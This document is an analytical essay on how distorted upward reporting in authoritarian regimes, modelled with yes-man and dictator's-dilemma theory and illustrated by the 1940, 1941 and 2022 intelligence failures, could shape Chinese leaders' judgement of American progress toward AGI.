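# Distorted reporting to leaders in authoritarian states and how they judge a rival's technology

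## How news of a rival's technology reaches an authoritarian leader

In upward reporting, lower officials pass information to the superiors who control their careers. Every large organisation depends on it, and in all of them people sometimes tell the boss less than they know. The problem is worse in an authoritarian state because the leader has few other sources of information, and no free press or opposition party will reliably correct a minister who has misled him. Distortion means any systematic gap between what a subordinate knows and what the superior hears, which excludes honest mistakes that could as easily have gone the other way. An official can distort a report by leaving a fact out, by falsifying it, by slanting (choosing true facts that point to a convenient conclusion) or by sending an accurate account too late.

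Officials in China face these temptations as officials elsewhere do, and China's leaders now need to follow an unusually hard subject, American progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, which is close to the definition in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Distorted reporting could make that progress look smaller or larger than it is, delay the news, or make little difference.

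A leader relies on what his officials tell him when he decides whether to race a rival, negotiate with it or attempt a preventive attack (a strike or act of sabotage meant to stop the rival from gaining a future advantage). Negotiation has already started between the United States and China, whose leaders, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

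### What a leader can get wrong

Reports to the leader can understate or overstate how close the United States is to AGI. They can also be accurate but late, leaving him less time to act. A leader who learns in December what his analysts knew in March has nine fewer months to respond.

An assessment of a rival's AI covers how advanced it is, how fast it is improving, and how much it matters. An official can be right about one of these and wrong about another. One might correctly report that the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, but miss that the gap is widening and understate the technology's importance by describing it as a matter for the commerce ministry. Another might get the speed right but greatly exaggerate the importance.

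The importance of a rival's technology is the hardest part of a report to check, because well-informed people disagree about it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials who want AI used widely at home in ways the state can monitor and steer. An official with that outlook could report every American test score accurately and still leave his superior far less impressed than researchers at an American laboratory would think he should be.

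Xi Jinping's behaviour alone does not show whether he has heard what the leading AI laboratories are predicting. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) recounts a Washington panel at which Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not already done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and listened to the laboratories' predictions, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart's answer is that China's leaders care more about adoption. But Xi may also appear calm because he never heard the predictions, or because he heard them and thought they were sales talk. Or he may have believed them and decided that factories matter more. Upward reporting has plainly failed only if he never heard them.

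Translation can also distort a report without anyone meaning to mislead. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, readers of Beijing's documents could safely assume the broader meaning in 2017, while the 2026 Five-Year Plan separates AGI from general-purpose large models. For some years, then, a faithful translator could have turned an American claim about matching the human mind into a claim about versatile software.

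### From the laboratory to the Standing Committee

Suppose an American company releases a model that can run a week-long software project without help. Engineers at a Chinese laboratory try it the same day and are alarmed. How does their alarm reach Xi Jinping?

The most detailed public account of how information reaches China's leaders is Sun's *Chinese National Security Decision-Making* (2013), based on interviews with Chinese officials and analysts in 2011, when Hu Jintao was leader. Much has changed since then. CNAS's *Beyond China's Black Box* (2024) still lists the flow of information to senior leaders among the "known unknowns" of Chinese policymaking, so any outline has to be pieced together from older interviews and fragments of newer evidence.

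Engineers do not write to the Politburo, so someone whose duty is to report to it has to pass on news of a rival's technology, perhaps a diplomat, a science official or an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Joske and Jeon (2025) found in *Redesigning state security* that the ministry has at least twenty numbered operational bureaus, including bureaus for technology research, intelligence analysis and foreign collection. It has probably added one for data and AI, but they infer that this bureau's purpose is to exploit the mass of data the ministry gathers through hacking and surveillance, which is a different job from judging how good an American model is. News can be lost at this first step because nobody asked for it.

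Mattis (2012), in *Beyond Spy vs. Spy*, argued that inward-focused security services tend to reinforce leaders' worst fears about foreign adversaries, and that China's civilian services had this focus. He also thought it highly likely that local procedures and biases influenced the reports that reached leaders, since most staff probably worked in provincial and local offices that answered partly to local Party committees. This local influence may be weaker now, as Joske and Jeon cite research arguing that the Party probably put the provincial departments directly under the Ministry of State Security in 2016. The ministry also has its own route to central leaders. Mattis testified in 2016 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the minister sits on the Party's leading groups for foreign affairs and other security matters.

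Reports pass through several levels of review inside a ministry. Sun gives the example of the Foreign Ministry, where a division in Beijing turns an embassy's cable into a research report. The report then goes to the deputy director of the department, the director, a vice minister and, if it is important enough, the minister. Each can comment and ask for revisions. In one extreme case, a report passed through ninety-nine officials. Reports on more important subjects need approval from higher up, so the most urgent news goes through the most reviewers.

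Reports are easiest to soften at this stage. Sun describes the people in the system as extremely risk-averse and reluctant to report findings that contradict conventional wisdom. Without lying, they can change "American companies may reach AGI within two years" to "American companies claim rapid progress". Small edits also add up. If each of four officials weakened a warning by a tenth, about two-thirds of its force would remain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). If one official softens the text and the next hardens it, the edits partly cancel and the main effect is delay.

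Some reports reach leaders without passing through the usual hierarchy. Think tanks attached to ministries send up regular reports on their own initiative and write others on commission, and Sun considers their foreign contacts a particular strength. Those contacts carry a risk, because the authorities have charged a growing number of think-tank experts with spying after dealings with foreigners. Scholars may therefore stay at home, leaving useful information they could have learned abroad unreported. State journalists also write restricted "internal reference" reports for officials, though AP's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship* found that tighter controls have made reliable information harder for them to get.

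For AI, the scientific route is probably the natural one. In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced an AI advisory committee of 27 people, whom CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Another commission advises the central leadership directly on science and technology, but when the South China Morning Post reported on it, the government had not disclosed its members or structure. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, sees as part of a return to a highly centralised, Party-led system like that of the Cold War. The Wire China reports that the commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's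 top body. A worried engineer who knows the right adviser might therefore be only a few intermediaries away from the leader.

Technology assessments do reach senior leaders. In 2019 a Chinese state science foundation paid six lead scholars and dozens of researchers to study "chokepoint" technologies, the foreign products that China could not easily replace. Some of the country's highest-level decision makers read the results, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*. The work on chips pointed to gaps in research funding and in the supply of talent. The gaps may well have been real, but they are also what one would expect researchers to find, and an adviser who hopes for a larger budget has some reason to describe a formidable American lead.

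Most written reports pass through the General Office of the Central Committee, whose duties include handling the leadership's paperwork. According to Tsai (2026), in *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, provincial offices may send up only a limited number of items. Guangxi may send two a day except in special circumstances, so news of a foreign AI model has to compete with news of floods and protests. The General Office also keeps direct "reporting points" in local departments, companies and schools, more than 200 of them in 2017, so that informants can bypass the layers above them. It rewards informants when leaders approve of what they send, which encourages them to report and presumably also to guess what leaders would like to read.

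Cai Qi has headed the General Office since March 2023. He also sits on the Standing Committee and is a vice-chairman of the National Security Commission. Most earlier directors had lower rank when they took the job. Someone in Cai's position manages the flow of documents and helps make the policy those documents concern, and would be well placed to hold a report back until a better moment.

Under Hu, by Sun's account, foreign affairs staff gathered studies within two days to a week and condensed them for a senior adviser, who briefed the leader. Large strategic questions then went to a nine-member Standing Committee, which usually debated until it reached a consensus. Xi has since taken more control of this process, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) documents. In November 2013 he established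 the Central National Security Commission, partly, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, to reduce stove-piping, in which agencies fail to share what they know with one another. Wuthnow (2022) nonetheless saw a blurred division of labour among the Party's commissions and few national security specialists on the Politburo. CNAS warns of a bottleneck around Xi and of groupthink among the loyalists he has chosen. An accurate report could therefore be delayed on its way to Xi, or reach him when nobody present has the standing to say that he has misread it.

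One channel bypasses most of the reporting chain. The Politburo holds regular study sessions, on topics that Xi picks, where an expert may speak to the leaders in person. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* notes that the April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018. According to the official account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, the members listened to a lecture and then discussed it. Xi also uses these sessions to signal his preferences to the bureaucracy, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in DigiChina's *Forum*. Officials at every level then know which view of AI he has endorsed, and they will draft the next report on an American model with that view in mind.

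### Reports on oneself and reports on a rival

Most of the evidence on distorted reporting in authoritarian states concerns officials' accounts of their own work, such as the harvest in their county or the outbreak in their city. *Information Politics in Dictatorships*, a survey of the political science, treats the problem as one of learning about threats to the regime, the performance of local agents and the state of society. Many of the remedies are also meant to improve domestic information. Tsai mentions a farmer whom Xi met while governing Zhejiang province and who reportedly still writes to him about conditions there. Such letters can expose a dishonest county official, but Xi will not learn much from them about a rival's technology, such as a data centre in Texas.

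A report on a foreign rival differs from one on a domestic harvest or outbreak because its author did not cause the news. An analyst who writes that an American company has pulled ahead is admitting no fault of his own. But for a ministry that has promised to close the gap with the United States, reporting that the Americans are two years ahead may be an admission about its own record. It is hard to report how advanced American technology is without implying something about that gap, which is partly domestic news. How far the evidence on harvests and outbreaks applies to American AI therefore depends a good deal on which officials handle the report.

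Chinese officials have misjudged the United States before. In October 2020 they came to fear that the American military might provoke a war to influence the presidential election. The fear was baseless, but it grew strong enough that senior American officials sent reassurances (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking*). The Chinese officials overestimated a threat, but their mistake concerned American intentions, not technology. The episode also doesn't show by itself that subordinates distorted anything. Burdette and colleagues separate the information a government has from its analysis of that information and from the authority to decide, and leaders can draw a badly mistaken conclusion from an honest report.

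News of American progress toward AGI could plausibly reach Chinese leaders in four ways. Officials afraid of delivering bad news might play the progress down, leading leaders to think AGI is further off than it is. Officials who want money, and security services that look for threats, might instead play it up. The truth might get through, but only after so much checking and waiting that little time remained to act on it. Or leaders might hear roughly the truth, because American AI is so public and Beijing has so many sources. No study has directly tested any of these possibilities, so the case for each rests on inference, chiefly from research on authoritarian government, Soviet and other historical cases, China's early reporting on COVID-19, and what Chinese leaders have said and done about AI in public.

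## Why subordinates shade their reports

Each of these four possibilities depends on what officials stand to gain or lose by telling the truth. Economists and political scientists have studied these incentives with small mathematical models in which a ruler or boss needs to know something that a subordinate knows better. The models mostly concern coups, popular unrest and office life, so applying them to reports on American AI takes some care.

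### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Ronald Wintrobe (1998) argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they really think. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every lyre prize. When their delegates applauded his singing after dinner, he announced that only the Greeks really listened to music. The cities would have sent the prizes whether or not he played well, so he could not learn from them how good he was.

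Wintrobe concluded that a ruler has more reason to be afraid as his power grows, because he cannot tell who opposes him. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to test this conclusion. In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always sees public support, while an unpopular one sees it only when people are frightened enough to fake it, which happens more often the more repressive he is.

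Suppose such a ruler starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that he is popular. If crowds would cheer only one unpopular ruler in five, a cheering crowd should raise his estimate to 68%. If they would cheer nine in ten, it should rise only to 32%. In the second case, he knows that the cheers mean very little, but he still has to decide whether to call out the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or leave them in barracks and risk losing power.

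Whether a ruler trusts a cheering crowd or calls out his forces depends on how repressive his regime is. A very repressive ruler calls them out, because he doubts the cheers and already pays the men. A moderately repressive one may gamble that the support is real. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania arguably lost that gamble in December 1989, when a crowd that Party officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered him. He was dead within four days. Under little repression, the cheers are mostly sincere and the dilemma disappears. Wintrobe was therefore right that a feared ruler loses information, but it doesn't follow that repression always leaves him less secure.

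A ruler can also get some of the information back. In an early version of this work, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) argued that the dilemma disappears if he can adjust punishments to produce whatever level of self-censorship he wants. In the later model, he can only ease the dilemma, by holding elections that he manages but can still lose. The version published in 2025 in the *American Journal of Political Science* adds that such elections may allow more repression.

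All of this concerns a ruler's standing at home. Wintrobe (2001) described the dilemma as every dictator's insecurity about how much support he has. A managed election can help him gauge discontent in the provinces, but not the progress of a laboratory in San Francisco. The part of the theory that does apply abroad is the lesson of Nero's prizes. If Chinese officials would report that the Americans are far from AGI whether or not it were true, their leaders learn nothing from the report, even when it is correct.

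### Why a ruler may prefer a worse adviser

Many rulers who cannot trust the crowd also avoid able advisers. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have spent much of two decades explaining why. In an earlier paper, "Dictators and Their Viziers", they argued that rulers trade competence for loyalty because an able adviser is best placed to notice when the ruler is in danger and change sides. In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists called this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

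Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, put the idea into a new model and added repression. From time to time their ruler is vulnerable. He can take costly precautions, or skip them and lose power if he was vulnerable after all. An adviser receives a signal about which it is, and the more competent the adviser, the more often the signal is right. An adviser who sees danger can warn the ruler and keep his wage. Or he can report that all is well and hope for a reward from the ruler's successor, at the risk of punishment if the ruler survives. He lies if the reward *R* is large enough:

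*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / *qθ*] × (*w* + *π*)

Here *w* is the adviser's wage, *π* the punishment, *q* the chance that the ruler is vulnerable and *θ* the share of signals that are right. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in ten and the adviser dislikes the punishment as much as he values his wage. An adviser who is right 60% of the time would betray the ruler only for more than 13 times his wage. One who is right 80% of the time would do it for 5.5 times his wage, and one who is right 95% of the time for about twice. The better adviser accepts less because he is more confident that the ruler will fall, and so has less fear of punishment.

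A ruler who kills his rivals is less likely to be challenged soon, but he also gives any successor a reason to kill him. With more to lose, he cares more about loyalty and picks a less capable adviser, which makes a fatal mistake more likely. Egorov and Sonin recognise that some autocrats appoint capable reformers late in their rule, but point out that Francisco Franco left Spain's 1957–59 reforms to technocrats after a steep fall in repression, as their model would predict.

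In this model the adviser lies only to reassure. When he sees no danger he says so, because a false alarm would gain him nothing. He lies because he expects to profit from his master's fall, and few analysts of American AI can be hoping for that, so the model gives little reason to think Chinese officials would play down an American lead in the same way. The model also predicts that rulers will choose less competent advisers, and this effect is more likely to apply to Chinese officials. Egorov and Sonin attribute the worst blunders of real dictators to inner circles that failed to warn them, not to treason. An adviser who doesn't understand AI could either understate or overstate an American lead.

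Even that effect may be weaker for AI than for most subjects. An able adviser is dangerous because he can tell when the ruler is weak, but a computer scientist who can judge an American model has no special insight into the ruler's weakness. A leader could fill the security posts with loyalists and still let a first-rate scientist brief him on AI.

Egorov and Sonin's surveys are more pessimistic. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), they write that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule. In *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024), they go further, arguing that ministries and intelligence services in such regimes fail to inform the ruler, and that rulers often structure them to do the opposite. In both surveys, they also warn against treating a game-theoretic model of a dictator and one subordinate as a description of a real dictatorship. China's reporting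 system has many subordinates, some of whom would gladly expose the others.

### Telling the boss what he already thinks

Subordinates can shade their reports even when they don't fear prison. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Canice Prendergast (1993) showed how this can happen in an ordinary firm simply because a boss wants people to work hard.

The economist Robin Hanson sets out the reasoning in *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to estimate some number. An employee can study the question, and the harder he works, the better his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever find out the true answer, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with his own estimate. The employee soon sees that the boss will rate his work more highly if he finds out what the boss believes and moves his answer toward it.

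Forecasts of AGI fit this description well. Suppose a vice minister thinks AGI is fifteen years away, and an analyst thinks the evidence points to four. Nobody can check either figure for years. The analyst writes "about ten", but might have written "two" if the vice minister had believed AGI was one year away. The vice minister takes the estimate as independent support for a long wait, when much of it reflects his own opinion.

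Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop performance pay to keep its workers honest. He also found that the urge to conform leads to more centralised decisions. A boss who cannot rely on what his staff tell him has less reason to delegate decisions to them.

Economists have disputed how general the result is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, proved that a well-designed contract can make a worker both try hard and tell the truth. But such a contract depends on the employer honoring it, and Egorov and Sonin argue in *Authoritarian Institutions* that authoritarian leaders find it especially hard to make binding promises because so little constrains them. An analyst in Beijing, for example, could not easily enforce a promise that accurate bad news will never hurt his career.

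Hanson objects that real bosses don't behave like the one in the model. A boss who wanted an independent estimate would hide his opinion until the last moment, but most bosses with yes-men make their views plain. Hanson suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors would think less of them if their staff disagreed with them. Both explanations fit a Chinese ministry, where officials at every level learn Xi's views from his Politburo study sessions, and a vice minister has good reason to want his department to agree.

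Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that the real problem is in government, because a firm full of flatterers loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a ministry faces no such correction. The paper is a free-market polemic with no measurements, and firms can flatter their chief executives for years before the money runs out. But its point about feedback is fair when applied to AGI. A ministry that misjudges the approach of AGI may not find out until it has arrived, whereas a finance ministry discovers a bad growth forecast within a year or so.

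Subordinates slant their advice even when they want nearly the same things as the boss. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), Che, Dessein and Kartik modeled an adviser who agrees with his principal about everything except the value of doing nothing. He recommends the project that looks better, even when both would be better off with another, because he fears the principal will otherwise choose none. By this logic, a patriotic Chinese scientist who is worried about American progress might describe the part that leaders will find easiest to act on, such as chips, and leave out something stranger that matters more.

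Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* explains why some subordinates contradict their superiors on purpose instead of conforming. If only the subordinate knows how good his information is, open disagreement can suggest that it is excellent. An ambitious young analyst might therefore exaggerate American progress because his department head dismisses it.

### Why the leader cannot simply correct for bias

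Leaders know that subordinates shade their reports. Xi worked his way up through the provinces and must have read, and presumably written, many optimistic reports. A rational leader can discount each report, meaning he corrects it for the slant he expects. If discounting worked perfectly, distortion would hardly matter.

Suppose that before any report arrives, a leader believes there is a 10% chance that the United States is close to AGI (his prior). His analyst studies the evidence and gets a signal, "close" or "not close", that is right 80% of the time whether or not the United States is close.

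In 1,000 such situations, the Americans would be close in 100. The analyst's signal would be "close" in 80 of those and "not close" in 20. In the other 900, it would be "close" in 180 and "not close" in 720. If the analyst reports honestly, the leader hears "close" 260 times. The report is true 80 of those times, so the leader should raise his belief to 80/260, or about 31%. He hears "not close" 740 times. The report is false 20 of those times, so he should lower his belief to 20/740, or about 3%. Even a good analyst's honest alarm is false more often than not, because the leader initially saw only a 10% chance that the Americans were close.

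If the analyst suppresses half of his "close" signals, he reports another 130 cases as "not close", 40 of them true alarms. He now gives 870 "not close" reports, and the Americans really are close in 60 of those cases. A leader who hears "not close" should therefore put the chance that they are close at 60/870, or about 7%, but one who trusts the analyst will lower it to 3%.

If the analyst exaggerates instead, reporting half of his "not close" signals as "close", he changes 370 reports. The Americans are actually close in only ten of those cases. Of the 630 "close" reports he now makes, 90 are true, so the probability that the Americans are close when he says so is 90/630, or about 14%. The trusting leader still raises his estimate to 31%.

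| What the analyst does | "Close": trusting leader | "Close": discounting leader | "Not close": trusting leader | "Not close": discounting leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 31% | 31% | 3% | 3% |
| Suppresses half of "close" signals | 31% | 31% | 3% | 7% |
| Turns half of "not close" signals into "close" | 31% | 14% | 3% | 3% |

Over all 1,000 cases, the discounting leader's belief averages 10%, the true rate, whether the analyst suppresses alarms or invents them. The trusting leader's belief averages about 6% with suppressed alarms and about 20% with invented ones. Discounting therefore removes the average error, but the leader still can't tell which of the 870 reassuring reports conceal an alarm.

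That loss matters once the leader has to act. Suppose he would start a crash AI programme if he thought the chance that the Americans were close was above 25%. With honest reports, he acts in 80 of the 100 cases where they are close. With half the alarms suppressed, he acts in only 40, however well he adjusts for the suppression. With exaggerated reports that he discounts perfectly, he never acts, because no report can raise his estimate above 14%. A leader who took the exaggerated reports at face value would act in 90 of the 100 cases, but he would also start 540 crash programmes when the Americans were not close. An analyst who exaggerates to a suspicious leader can therefore leave him as passive as one who hides the news.

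Suspicion can also make a leader quicker to act. Suppose he sees a 7% chance that a rival is close and would act at 5%. A "not close" report that he believed was honest would lower his estimate to 3%, and he could hold off. If he suspects suppression, he stays at 7% and acts. Similarly, the very repressive ruler in Gehlbach and colleagues' model calls out his troops despite the cheering.

The example also applies to a loyal but dull adviser who always reports honestly but is right only 60% of the time. A "close" report from this adviser would move the leader's estimate from 10% to 14%, and a "not close" report would move it to 7%. The able analyst's dishonest reports produced the same figures, one from exaggerating and the other from suppressing. A leader who replaces a dishonest expert with an honest but less able adviser may therefore gain nothing.

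All this assumes that the leader knows how and how often his analyst distorts reports, which is a strong assumption. If he wrongly suspects an honest analyst of exaggerating, he will treat a 31% warning as a 14% one and underrate the danger. He could learn an official's habits in reporting harvests by comparing many years of reports with the grain actually delivered. He can't build a similar record for warnings that the United States is about to reach AGI for the first time, because that can happen only once.

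Asking a second analyst helps if the two work separately. Two independent, honest "close" reports would raise the leader's belief from 10% to 64%. If the second analyst copies the first, the leader's belief should stay at 31%. In Hanson's account of the yes-man model, bosses may also reward people for agreeing with their colleagues, so the second analyst has a reason to find out what the first wrote.

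### Which way the error runs

This body of theory doesn't settle whether Chinese leaders would overestimate or underestimate how close the United States is to AGI. If officials write what their leader already believes, the direction of the error depends on that belief. A leader who regards AGI as American sales talk will read reports of modest progress, while one who is very worried about it will read alarming reports, and both will feel well informed.

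How subordinates shade their reports also depends on who would be blamed and who would gain. Some ministries have a record to defend, and some advisers want a bigger budget. Intelligence services would be blamed for missing an American breakthrough, so they have reason to warn of one early and often.

The same office can have reasons both to understate and to overstate a rival's lead. If a science ministry reports that the United States is far ahead, the report reflects badly on the ministry's last five years of work but helps it argue for next year's budget. Which way the ministry shades the report may depend on something as small as whether the minister is new and can blame his predecessor for the gap.

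## The view that American progress would be understated

The ministries responsible for catching up with American AI have reason to make the gap look small, because a large one would reflect badly on their record. Their leader may also want it to look small. If he has told officials that the West is declining and that self-reliance is working, they can tell which reports he would welcome, whether or not he meant to signal it. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, knowing this is enough to make them shift their estimates toward his opinion.

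An official could usually play down American progress without lying. He could report accurately that the best Chinese models on sale score almost as well as the American ones, and leave out what American companies were testing internally. He could describe every delayed data centre in Texas and skip the ones that opened on time. If AGI didn't arrive that year, nobody would ask what he had omitted.

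Historical support for this view comes from cases in which an authoritarian ruler badly misjudged what a rival could or would do. Three of the best known involve German air intelligence in 1940, Soviet military intelligence in 1941 and Russian reporting on Ukraine before the 2022 invasion.

### British fighters in 1940

On 16 July 1940, as the Battle of Britain was beginning, the Luftwaffe's intelligence department under Joseph Schmid completed an assessment of the Royal Air Force (RAF). The department estimated that British industry could build 180 to 300 fighters a month, and predicted that bombing and shortages of raw materials would reduce output. British factories averaged 450 to 500 a month from July to September, according to the RAF historian Cox in *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*. Britain therefore built at least 1,350 fighters over those three months,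 while Schmid's figures allowed for at most 900.

Schmid's superiors were already confident. Hermann Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, thought it could defeat the RAF's fighters in four days, and Hitler was convinced that the British were weak and would come to terms. Schmid knew Göring's prejudices well, because he had also worked in Göring's ministerial office, and he had a reputation for embellishing reports to suit them. His July assessment rated the twin-engined Bf 110 as better than the British Hurricane. Göring was very proud of his Bf 110 units, and Cox thinks Schmid almost certainly embellished the rating to please him. Officers had also seen General Felmy punished for candour. Soon after the war began, Felmy reported serious weaknesses in the Luftwaffe, and Hitler had him relieved of his post on a pretext.

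Flattery is a less convincing explanation for the production estimate. The same assessment credited the British with about 900 fighters, roughly 30% too many, and someone trying to please Göring would be unlikely to overstate the enemy's strength. The History Man at Large (2011), a history blog, attributes the production estimate to outdated information. Before the war, the Germans had correctly put maximum British production at 200 fighters a month. Once the fighting started, they had little evidence except aerial photographs, and they never updated the figure to allow for Britain's emergency factory programme.

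Schmid therefore overestimated how many fighters Britain had and underestimated how fast it was building more. Someone reporting on American AI could easily make the second mistake, because anyone can test a model already on sale, but it is much harder to tell what a laboratory will have in a year.

German estimates got worse during the battle. Luftwaffe intelligence claimed 644 British aircraft destroyed between 12 and 19 August; the true figure was 141. By early September, according to the Government of Canada's *Unrealistic expectations* (2020), Göring insisted the British had only 150 fighters left. At a conference that month, one senior commander, Albert Kesselring, declared the RAF's fighter force destroyed, while another, Hugo Sperrle, thought it had 1,000 aircraft. Kesselring's view prevailed. The Luftwaffe turned to bombing London, which gave the RAF time to repair its airfields.

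Air forces in democracies can also badly overcount the aircraft they shoot down. Between 8 and 16 August, British defences claimed 501 German aircraft as definitely destroyed, when the real number was 283. But the British exaggerated their claims by less than a factor of two, and the Germans by more than a factor of four. British intelligence also corrected mistakes more easily. In early July, Churchill's scientific adviser openly doubted its estimate that German bombers could drop 4,800 tons of bombs a day, and its analysts, using new decrypts, cut the figure to 1,800. Cox found that the Luftwaffe's analysts, by contrast, kept repeating their errors.

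### Warnings of a German attack in 1941

In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, summarized for Stalin the evidence that Germany was preparing to attack. Intelligence that month included three versions of the German plan, one of them correct, according to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*. Golikov passed the warnings on but labelled them probable disinformation.

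Stalin was certain that Hitler would not attack until he had settled his war with Britain. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, describes what happened to two of Stalin's military intelligence chiefs. Ivan Proskurov insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that didn't fit Stalin's preconceptions, and he prospered. In March, Golikov already knew that he had replaced Proskurov, though he couldn't have known that Proskurov would be shot.

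Still, an honest analyst might also have had doubts. *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (*Stalin's Missed Chance*), by the Russian historian Meltyukhov, describes one of the best early warnings. In late December 1940 the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March. A second message in January confirmed this but added that the Germans expected to defeat Britain first. The informant had not seen the order. Hitler's directive called for preparations to be complete by 15 May and for the Soviet Union to be defeated even before the war with Britain was over. The messages were right that Hitler was preparing to attack, but they gave the wrong date and supported Stalin's mistaken belief that Germany would deal with Britain first. Other historians dispute Meltyukhov's larger claim that Stalin was planning to attack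 first, but the messages contained these errors whether or not he is right about that.

The warnings reached Stalin despite Golikov's labels. By one count, he received 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Six days before the invasion, an emergency message from Berlin gave the exact date, 22 June. In a memoir account carried in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, recalled that the message went straight to the top leadership and that Stalin sent for him the next day. Steury agrees with Murphy that the Soviet agencies served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. If so, 1941 is mostly a case of a leader rejecting accurate reports. More honest officials might do little to correct a Chinese leader who had already made up his mind about AGI.

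Golikov's warnings were also about what Germany intended to do, whereas a report on AGI is mainly about what a rival can do. Soviet intelligence had a different record on German weapons. At the end of 1938 it estimated that Germany had 7,300 tanks, but eight months later the Germans had only 3,474. It also estimated that Germany built 330 to 350 aircraft a month in 1939, when the real figure was 690. Schmid made the same two mistakes about Britain, overestimating the weapons in service and underestimating production. Stalin had no obvious wish to hear that Germany had twice as many tanks as it did. Production may simply be hard to see from abroad, in which case an official can underestimate a rival's speed without being afraid of anyone.

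The German side of the invasion is a better example of a ruler underestimating a rival's weapons. According to Meltyukhov, Hitler mostly saw material that agreed with his view of the Soviet Union as a colossus with feet of clay. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that if anyone had said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks, he would have answered, "You are crazy!" German officers who suspected that the Soviet Union had far more tanks than Hitler thought could presumably have predicted that reaction. Hitler also said that he would have invaded anyway, so an accurate report might have changed little.

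### Ukraine before the invasion of 2022

Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, had spent decades spying on Ukraine. Its Ukraine unit grew from 30 officers in 2019 to as many as 160 by the summer of 2021, according to Ukrainian officials. The FSB also had access to good polling. In April 2021, a firm with close ties to the FSB found that 84% of Ukrainians would see a further Russian advance as an occupation and 2% as a liberation. A second poll, in late January 2022, found that 48% were ready to defend the country.

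The FSB's reports to the Kremlin were apparently much more optimistic. Western and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post (Miller and Belton, *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*) that the agency kept predicting a warm welcome for Russian troops. Former FSB officers said in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) that their colleagues would report that Ukraine's regions had no real connection with the government in Kyiv and were keen to join Russia. The main informants were Ukrainian officials who had fled to Russia since 2014, many of whom were using the FSB for their own ends.

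Putin was ready to believe such reports. In July 2021 he had published a long essay arguing that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), an investigation that draws on more than 100 interviews, mentions Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight an invasion. That is far below the poll's 48%, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since people who tell a pollster they would defend their country may not all fight.

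Three days before the invasion, Putin convened his security council and asked its members, one by one, for their support. A Russian insider said that Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, had information that didn't match what everyone else was saying. On camera, Naryshkin stammered through a confused answer. Dmitry Kozak, Putin's chief negotiator on Ukraine, told Putin that an invasion would be a disaster, but off camera and far too late. Six months into the war, American officials had seen no sign that Putin had punished any of his spy chiefs, even though their agencies had been wrong.

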